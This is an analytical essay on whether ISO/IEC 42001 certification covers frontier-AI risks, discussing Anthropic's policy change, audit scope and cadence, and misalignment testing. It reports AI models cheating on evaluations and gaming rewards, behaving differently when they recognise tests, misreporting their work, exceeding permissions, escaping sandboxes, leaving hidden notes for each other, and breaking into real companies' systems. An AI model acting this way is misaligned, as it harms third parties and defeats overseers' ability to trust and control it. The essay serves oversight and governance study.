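The row with the best fit in the table is revision of the policy, and Anthropic provided a good test of it in February 2026. Until then its policy was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put it. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. (GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.)

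Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The current version keeps two promises to delay, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but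 the old pledge would have required a pause.

An auditor asking Anthropic about the change that spring would first have had to establish what the pledge counted as under the standard. It might have been part of the AI policy, a risk criterion, a control in the Statement of Applicability, or a separate policy outside the certificate's scope. In the last case, the standard would hardly have applied.

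If the pledge was part of the AI policy, clause 5.2 would have governed its content. That clause requires a policy to suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system, but it does not require a promise to pause. Under Annex B's guidance, the company should review its policy when business circumstances change. Clause 9.3 requires top management to consider changes outside the company, and a note to clause 4.1 gives competition as an example. These provisions would have supported Anthropic's decision, which was based on what competitors might do.

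Clause 6.3 would have required Anthropic only to plan the change. Under Anthropic's current rules, the board must approve a policy change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If Anthropic took similar steps in February, it did far more than the clause requires.

The auditor would have had more to check if Anthropic had listed the pledge as a control. To remove it, Anthropic would then have had to update the Statement of Applicability, give a reason, and get a manager to accept any additional risk that remained. The removal would also very likely have counted as a significant change under clause 8.2, so the auditor could have asked for a new risk assessment and recorded a nonconformity if there wasn't one. That might have delayed the change by some weeks but would not have stopped it, because Anthropic could have concluded in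 the assessment, as it did in public, that pausing alone might make the world less safe.

Clause 10.1 requires continual improvement, but the standard's definitions would weaken an auditor's case that a company breaches the clause by dropping its strictest promise. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. By this definition, a company that drops a difficult plan can become more effective, because it is no longer measured against that plan.

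If Anthropic had kept the pledge in its management system and then broken it by training a dangerous model without the safeguards, the auditor could have recorded a nonconformity against the company's own requirements. Instead, Anthropic changed the rule before it had to choose whether to break it, and the standard gives an auditor almost no grounds to object to that. An outside obligation would have helped, because clause 5.2 requires a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which can come from a law or contract. But Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary.

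It is not obvious that a management standard should prevent such changes. In April 2026 Anthropic used the same freedom to let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A clause that stopped companies from weakening their promises would also discourage them from making ambitious ones. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are close, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for that case.

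Anthropic's argument for the change depends on other developers being free to continue, so it would be much weaker if they all faced the same limit. Anthropic suggests that, until governments act, standards bodies and auditors might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. An auditor certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 could not enforce such a limit using the clauses alone, because the developer could still rewrite it before the next audit.

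## Does the standard recognise misalignment as a source of risk?

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A developer concerned about sabotage has to consider the model itself as well as its users. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Misalignment can be minor, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test and reports that every test passes. Neither the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 nor its 38 controls mention misalignment, so a developer looking for it would turn to Annex C, which lists possible sources of risk.

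### The seven risk sources

Annex C takes up less than three pages in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. It lists eleven objectives an organisation might set, such as fairness and safety, and seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle, and technology readiness. For detail, it refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, which has the same seven sources according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. Annex B of that guidance, which a user reposted on Scribd as *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management*, describes them at greater length.

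The risk source that sounds closest to misalignment is "level of automation". ISO/IEC 42001 gives it one sentence, which says that automation can affect safety, fairness or security. ISO/IEC 23894 adds the danger of handing control to a person who has too little time or is not paying attention. An example would be a self-driving car whose driver has fallen asleep. The weak point in that example is the person, and neither document considers a system that carries on when it should stop and ask for permission.

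For machine learning, both documents concentrate on data. They warn that poor data can make a system unfair or unsafe, and that attackers can poison the data. ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that a system that keeps learning during use can change its behaviour unexpectedly. That is quite close to misalignment, but a model can also acquire unintended behaviour before release, even from accurate data, if its training rewards the wrong thing. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to make unfinished tasks look finished.

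Annex C treats explainability as giving outsiders appropriate information, while ISO/IEC 23894 recognises that a developer may also be unable to tell why its own system made a decision, or whether it will decide correctly in every case. This inability would make misalignment harder to find, but it is not itself misalignment. Neither document mentions that a model can give a clear but false explanation of its work.

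The other four sources are less closely related to misalignment. Hardware covers faulty components. Complex environments are those, like a busy road, where developers cannot foresee every situation. The life-cycle entry in ISO/IEC 23894 includes reuse, with the example of using software designed to find faces in social-network photos to identify suspects in surveillance footage. Technology readiness is the broadest, because it covers immature technology whose risks are unknown or hard to assess. A developer could reasonably classify misalignment under technology readiness, but its staff would not learn from the entry what to look for.

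All seven describe systems that work badly, or that people build, supply or use badly. They don't cover a capable system that acts against its instructions or behaves differently during testing.

### Naming the risk

The gap in Annex C does not stop organisations from treating misalignment as a source of risk. ISO labels the annex "informative", unlike Annexes A and B, and its opening paragraph says the list is not exhaustive. The preview of ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), says that AI systems can introduce new or emergent risks and advises organisations to set up ways of identifying them.

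The standard's definition of risk is also broad enough to cover misalignment. Clause 3.7 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note defines an effect as a deviation from the expected. A misaligned model may behave differently from how its developer expects.

Once a developer has identified misalignment as a risk, it must document that risk and include it in its Statement of Applicability, together with the controls for it. A note to the standard's definition of the statement requires this for every identified risk. An auditor could then follow up on the entry.

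A developer's risk assessment might still miss misalignment, because it starts from the developer's own AI objectives. If the only objective is to complete customers' tasks quickly, a model that exceeds its permissions but finishes the task could look like a success. The impact assessment might catch the problem, but it concentrates on deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a misaligned model may behave badly even when it is used properly. Annex C suggests safety as an objective, but describes it as an expectation about a system "under defined conditions", and misalignment may matter most in conditions that nobody has defined.

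The result is an incentive not to test models for deception. A developer that tests for it and finds some can hardly leave misalignment out of its risk assessment, while one that never tests has less to record.

### When a model recognises a test

If the developer does identify misalignment as a risk, it might treat that risk by training the model to stay within its permissions. Clause 8.3 requires the developer to verify that the treatment works, so it tests the model. But a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, so a passed test may not show that the treatment works.

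In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios. After extra training against such behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4 per cent of cases, down from 13 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they thought their alignment was being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

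This weakens the statistics a developer might show an auditor. If a model breaks its limits in none of 300 independent tests, the developer can normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, though even a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 violations in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model behaves better in tests, even 3,000 clean results would be weak evidence of how often it breaks its limits in real use.

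Results can also depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at leaving forbidden targets alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order when it simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the results do not strictly contradict OpenAI's. But a developer that had run only OpenAI's exercises would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

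Annex B's advice to make assessments resemble actual use is better suited to misalignment than to dangerous capabilities, because a realistic test is harder for a model to recognise. The annex also mentions deliberately introducing false data or processes to see how a system performs, which an auditor could read as support for placing temptations in a test. Neither passage includes a check on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

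### GPT-5.6 Sol and the score that cheating spoiled

A model can also make a test of its abilities unreliable by cheating. METR tested Sol before its release in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often tried to cheat. R&D World reported that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated.

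METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. Its usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

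The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about how to score cheating. Clause 9.1 leaves that decision to the certified developer, though the developer must choose methods that "ensure valid results". An auditor could ask how the developer treats cheating and whether it applied the same rule to its previous model. METR's usual rule seems sensible, but it can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. The rule also depends on METR detecting the cheating, since any it missed would count as success.

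The cheating attempts make the capability score less certain. They are also evidence of misalignment, because the model used methods the testers had prohibited. A good management system would therefore use them in assessing both capability and misalignment. If the developer files the results only under performance, the staff responsible for misalignment may never see them.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

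OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the release because the model fell short in internal tests of safety and alignment.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done.

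OpenAI has given few details that outsiders could check. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations. These reports also do not give failure rates or explain what results would have been acceptable.

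Still, the case is good evidence that testing for misalignment can work. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one, and OpenAI acted on a bad result despite having a commercial reason to ignore it. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

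A certified developer could have made the same decision under the deployment control, A.6.2.5, but only if its release requirements already included honest reporting and respect for permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have looked like an improvement if the developer had measured only how many difficult tasks the model finished.

### What a risk entry could contain

Alder, the stricter of the two hypothetical developers from the earlier example, now wants to offer its model as an agent that repairs customers' software with little supervision. The table shows an entry for misalignment that would satisfy the clauses and gives the main basis for each part.

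| Part of the entry | What Alder writes | Basis in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training rewards finished repairs, so the model may exceed its permissions or misreport its work in order to finish | 6.1.2: identify risks |
| Consequence | Lost or exposed data for customers and the public; damage to software that many others use; legal claims against Alder | 6.1.2: consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies |
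| Likelihood | At least one serious violation a year is likely; clean test results alone cannot lower this estimate | 6.1.2: realistic likelihood, where applicable |
| Evidence | Violation rates in realistic tests, with signs that the model recognised a test; logs of real use; past incidents; an outside evaluation | 8.2: records of assessments; 9.1: valid methods |
| Control | Access limits that the model cannot change; human approval for deleting data or publishing software; automatic comparison of logs with the model's reports | 6.1.3: necessary controls, also listed in the Statement of Applicability |
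| Check on the control | Staff stage violations and record how many the monitoring catches and how quickly | 8.3: verify effectiveness |
| Residual risk | Harm within the model's permitted access, and violations that monitoring misses; accepted for this model only | 6.1.3: approval by designated management |
| Owner | The head of safety, who can suspend the agent | 5.3 and A.3.2: roles and responsibilities |

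The standard does not require this layout, an owner for each risk, or the outside evaluation that Alder has asked for.

The control and the check on it are the most useful parts, because they depend less on the model behaving well. Alder can test an access limit without knowing what the model would do when unobserved. Alder can also compare the model's account of its actions with automatic logs, which Annex B recommends for systems an organisation deploys. That would help with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not always describe its actions accurately.

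Alder could use the questions in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* for the evidence. METR suggests examining a developer's internal incidents, such as those at OpenAI in July 2026, and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. A falling rate of visible violations could mean that the model has improved, or that training has removed only the signs staff know how to spot. METR also recommends analysing whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. A developer can do this analysis even if its tests suggest that the model is well behaved.

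Birch, the less strict developer, could write a much shorter entry. Birch might list machine learning as the source, incorrect output as the consequence and testing before release as the control, and have its head of product accept a low residual risk. If an auditor asked for proof that the control works, Birch would produce a report showing that the model had passed its tests. An auditor who knew about models that recognise tests might ask for more evidence, but the required training for auditors does not cover this.

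### Whether misalignment needs its own category

The best support in the text for leaving the categories alone is the note to clause 6.1.1 that lets each organisation adopt its own view of risk. The same note allows an organisation to borrow a definition from elsewhere, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety. This would help with the problem of narrow objectives, because safety standards usually start from hazards (things that could cause harm), and a model that ignores its permissions is a hazard whatever its developer's objectives are. A draft European standard takes that approach. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it would require providers to identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights and to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, though it would not specify the acceptable levels.

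Defenders of the existing categories could add that misalignment covers several problems. A badly chosen reward, a false report and an unauthorised action may need different remedies, and a single heading might hide the differences. Alder wrote a thorough entry without guidance from Annex C.

The case for a named category is that people tend to choose remedies that fit the category a risk is filed under. If Birch files misalignment under machine learning, Annex C will direct its staff to data quality. Under explainability they may improve documentation, and under automation they may train operators to take over promptly. All three could be worthwhile, but none would stop a model from exceeding its permissions or reveal that it behaves differently when tested. A named category would also give auditors unfamiliar with misalignment a reason to ask about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose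 models already names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

The second argument seems stronger to me for frontier developers, provided the category describes the problem in enough detail for them to identify the right tests. The ISO and IEC subcommittee has drafted something like this in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 25568. The subcommittee opened a ballot on the project on 30 October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*, and ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 25568* records a committee draft on 8 May 2026.

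ISO's undated early draft, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, lists accidental misalignment and badly specified goals as reasons a model might not operate as intended. It also warns of "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to act differently under human supervision to earn higher rewards. It identifies reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine its rewards, as a new source of risk. The draft explains that a model can manipulate those rewards and behave differently when unsupervised. This is much closer to the findings on o3 than anything in Annex C.

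However, the draft does not apply this point to testing. The same table of risk sources treats testing data and the way testers carry out tests as the same source of risk as in conventional AI. But if a model may behave differently when unsupervised, its developer can no longer rely on testing as it would for conventional AI. The parts on treatment and controls also look unfinished, since the contents page lists both on the same page as six of the risk analyses. Later drafts may have fixed this.

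ISO has since listed the document as a draft technical specification in the approval phase. Even once published, it will contain guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor could not record a nonconformity against a developer solely for ignoring it. A developer could still take controls from it, because clause 6.1.3 allows an organisation to draw on existing sources when Annex A is not enough. But Birch would not have to use it until the subcommittee added its contents to ISO/IEC 42001.

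## Does the management system reach training, research and internal deployment?

Alder's risk entry for misalignment concerns an agent that the company sells. Long before any sale, Alder has to train the underlying model and test it with hacking tools, and its engineers may spend months using it to write code. ISO/IEC 42001 lets Alder decide what its management system covers. If Alder has left those earlier stages out, the entry does little to address misalignment in them.

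### How a developer draws the boundary

Clause 1 applies the standard to organisations that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Alder does both, since it sells a model and its engineers use one. But clause 1 only determines who can adopt the standard. Under clause 4.3 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the organisation decides what its management system covers. Alder must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when it sets this scope, and it must document the result. The clause does not require the scope to include any particular activity.

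Two notes in the definitions increase the effect of this choice. If an organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part within the scope, and "top management" means the people who direct that part. Suppose Alder certifies only the division that sells the repair agent. Every sentence that begins "The organization shall" then binds only that division, and the division's head can issue the AI policy, provide the resources and carry out the management review without the chief executive taking part. This is reasonable for a conglomerate that wants to certify its bank but not its shipping line. At a frontier developer, though, the division sells what the research staff have made, and its head probably can't stop a training run.

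The certification body is a partial check on what Alder leaves out, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Training the repair agent's model is surely a significant process, so an auditor could object if Alder excluded it. The auditor couldn't make the same objection about a research model that Alder never plans to sell, because that model isn't part of the AI system on the certificate.

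### What the clauses say about development

Within the management system's boundary, the standard applies well before release. Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing what can result from developing, providing and using AI systems. Its next sentence is narrower and requires the assessment to determine the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. A developer could therefore read the clause as covering what a model might do during training, or as starting at release. Annex A supports the first reading, because three of its four controls on impact assessment refer to the whole life cycle.

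Control A.6.1.3 requires documented processes for responsible design and development. Annex B suggests that these include change control, approvals at various stages and attention to whether people can control the system. Anthropic did work of this kind in early 2026. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of them, and each had to pass a new review before the company used it again.

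An auditor would recognise all this as change control. Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. An auditor could have found this problem by comparing the warnings with the reviewers' decisions, without any expertise in machine learning. Anthropic's announcement does not give the scope of its certification, so we can't tell whether its auditors had reason to look.

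The control on event logs, A.6.2.8, is looser. The developer decides in which phases to keep logs, but must at least keep them "when the AI system is in use". An internal coding agent is in use as soon as an engineer gives it a task. A training run is harder to describe as use, even though a model in reinforcement learning now runs programs and sends requests to other computers, much as it would for a customer. An evaluation could be classed as use or not. Annex B's guidance concerns logs for systems that the organisation deploys, so a developer could conclude that it need not log training or testing.

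Few would, because researchers need those records themselves. More seriously, the control doesn't require anyone to read the logs. Annex B lists the events to monitor and how staff review the logs only as things the technical documentation can include. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of what their models were doing but weren't checking enough of those records.

### Three scopes for one developer

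Alder could apply for certification with a scope that names one product, all its models and products, or the entire company. Microsoft's certificate for its Copilot assistants resembles the first option, and OpenAI's description of its management system resembles the second. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a scope statement that covers the entire company.

| Activity | The repair agent only | All AI models and products | The whole company, including research |
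|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Inside if it produces the agent's model; otherwise outside | Inside for models Alder sells; disputable for one it will never release | Inside |
| Evaluation with tool access | Inside if it tests the agent or its model; otherwise outside | Inside for the same models as the training run | Inside, including tests that a partner runs for Alder |
| Internal coding agent | Outside, except as a tool that Alder documents | The model is inside; the engineers' use of it may not be | Inside |
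| Top management | Head of the division | Probably the chief executive | The chief executive |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in because wording such as OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models" is ambiguous. A research model that no customer will ever use is out of scope if "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, but in scope if it describes only the products.

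OpenAI also limits its claim to its roles as producer and provider. Under a note to clause 4.1, AI producers include testers, evaluators and operators, so evaluations fit the stated roles. The same note lists AI users under customers, a role OpenAI does not mention. The claim therefore covers OpenAI's testing of a coding agent more clearly than its engineers' daily use of that agent.

Alder has reasons to prefer the narrower scope in the first column. A wider scope means more days of auditing, more secrets disclosed to the auditors and more places where they could find a nonconformity. Customers who look only for the name of the standard will see it with either scope.

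### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. The agents, which were copies of a model working on separate tasks, mostly had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May one of them left a note for the others in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. By 26 May another had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

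A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand how significant they were. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

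OpenAI had meanwhile restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents looking for a way to pass the evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July. Over the next two days they broke into its production systems, and they ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not receive its own alert until 19 July, when the agents already had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. It connected the two events on 20 July.

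OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. A management system that covered only a commercial product would therefore have had almost nothing to record, even though the models had broken into another company.

If the evaluation was in scope, clause 10.2, on correcting failures, would have applied from late May, because OpenAI had configured the agents' environments to keep them offline and an agent that went online had breached that restriction. The July repair would have failed the clause's review of whether a remedy worked, because the agents were back online by the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The outage and the rebuilding were also significant changes, so under clause 8.2 OpenAI should have had a new risk assessment to show an auditor before it restarted the evaluations.

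The late-May warning is also a test of clause 5.3, which requires a company to assign and communicate responsibilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Months earlier, an auditor could have asked who had to be told when an agent left its test environment, and might not have received a clear answer. Following the standard would not have revealed the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited.

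OpenAI was already using software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

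The outside investigation was also limited. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the warning in late May or the alert on 19 July, which an auditor of a management system would most want to examine.

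Besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

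These measures would make good controls in a Statement of Applicability, because an auditor can check each one against records. If the management system covered only a product, its top management would have no authority over research and could not have ordered them.

None of this shows that OpenAI's certificate failed. OpenAI has not published the certificate's date or exact scope, so the auditors may not have examined the research systems, or may have done their audit after the incident. No certification body seems to have commented publicly on this incident or on Anthropic's.

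### Anthropic's models in a partner's test environment

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own evaluation records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had Claude entering the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through an environment built by Irregular, which runs such tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

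In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

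Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July. It later paused training in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed a manual review.

The standard fits this failure better than it fits OpenAI's, because much of this one was ordinary mismanagement between a company and its supplier. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until the July review. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control externally provided processes that are relevant to its management system, and control A.10.2 requires it to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners.

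An auditor could have found this weakness without seeing any of the six runs. Reading 100 of the 141,006 runs at random would have given about a 0.4 per cent chance of finding one of them. But an auditor who asked which of the two companies checks that the environment is offline, and asked to see the record of the last check, might have found the problem in an afternoon. Anthropic's new rules for partners require this check before every evaluation, as well as live monitoring, a supervised attempt by the model to escape from the environment, and prompts that forbid internet access instead of claiming that none exists.

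Anthropic also looked for the same fault elsewhere, as clause 10.2 requires, and eventually did so thoroughly. In a later assessment, it explained that its July search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious. It also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were mainly operational failures, because it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Closing the open network connection would not have addressed this second cause.

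The delay in finding the incidents is worrying. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for more than six months. Clause 9.1 lets developers decide when to review for such incidents, so a developer that checked a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic generally did, could have satisfied it.

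A developer might also have had defensible reasons for leaving these tests out of its scope. Anthropic notes that an exercise containing only fictional targets may look low-risk. Before July 2026, a company filling in Alder's table could have ranked such an exercise among its lowest concerns.

Some testing is beyond the management system's reach, whatever scope the developer chooses. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic can set conditions for such tests, but its auditors have no right to inspect a government body.

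### Harm from a model that nobody outside can use

Both companies' models did their damage during evaluations. Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model for real work, can last much longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) argues that internal deployment can cause severe harm even if the model is never released. A company may keep its most advanced systems entirely for its own use, and outside researchers understand these systems least.

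*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) helps explain where the harm could come from by identifying three features of internal use: the company configures the model differently, gives it privileged access, and applies it to high-stakes work. Using an agent to help train the next model involves all three. If the agent introduces a fault into the training code, deliberately or not, the fault could affect a model that millions of people later use. By then, it might be very difficult to reconstruct what the agent did.

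The July break-in supports a weaker version of the argument. It shows that an unreleased model can harm a company that has never used it and can take control of some of its developer's computers. But the damage was limited, and the agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, not doing daily work. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. An internal coding agent with similar protection would presumably be less dangerous than the test agents.

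A developer's most capable model may be an internal one. On 14 August Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it. If a developer in this position limited its certification to its products, its management system would not cover its strongest model.

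Safeguards can also be missing for people who are neither customers nor employees. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who checked the filters only on the public product would have found them working.

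Small models can cause trouble too. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post from late October, reports that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam. The assignment sounds more like preparing training or test material than work for a customer. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires monitoring only above a certain capability level, would not have covered a model this small.

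*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a system, so a model kept inside the company attracts few duties. ISO/IEC 42001 has one advantage here, because it covers how a company works whether or not it has released a system. If the scope were the whole company, Alder would have to assess the risks of its internal coding agent, log the agent's use and decide where people must supervise it. The A.9 controls on responsible use would also apply to Alder's engineers.

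The release requirements in control A.6.2.5 apply before "deployment", but the standard's list of definitions does not include that term. If Alder takes deployment to mean release to customers, its engineers can use a new model for months before the model has to pass the release tests. An auditor could object that installing an agent on the company's own network is deployment in the ordinary sense. Annex B gives this objection some support because it mentions systems that run on an organisation's premises.

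An auditor may also be able to insist on a wider scope, but this is less certain. The standard defines an interested party as anyone who can affect an activity or be affected by it, and a developer has to consider interested parties' requirements when it sets its scope. Hugging Face now clearly meets that definition for OpenAI's cyber evaluations. After July 2026, Alder would find it hard to argue that its own evaluations concerned no one else. But clause 4.2 still lets Alder choose which of those requirements to address. If Alder certified only the repair agent, an auditor would have little basis for bringing in a research model that belonged to no product, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

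## Can yearly audits keep pace with model releases?

Even if Alder put the whole company inside its management system, outside auditors would visit only about once a year, and frontier developers release models much more often. Defenders of certification reply that auditors check the process behind the releases, and that this process can stay sound while the models change. Their argument depends heavily on what the developer does between visits.

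### The three-year cycle

A certificate lasts three years from the certification body's decision. Under the ISO/IEC 17021-1 rules that NABCB reproduces, the body carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years and must complete a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision. After that, the rules require only one audit in each calendar year, so they would allow a gap of 21 months between audits, from March of one year to December of the next.

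A surveillance audit must cover internal audits, the management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities, any changes and a few other subjects. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes these audits as abbreviated reviews focused on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The developer's risk criteria fall under clause 6, so a surveillance audit may give them little attention unless they have changed. Auditors review every requirement again at recertification.

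A certification body can also audit a client at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or respond to a change, but it has to hear about the change first. Clients must report without delay anything that could affect whether their management system still meets the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists new owners, new sites, a different scope, the departure of key managers or technical staff, and major changes to the management system as examples, but not the release of a new model. A developer might therefore not have to report releasing a far more capable model under the same procedures, although it would probably have to report replacing its head of safety.

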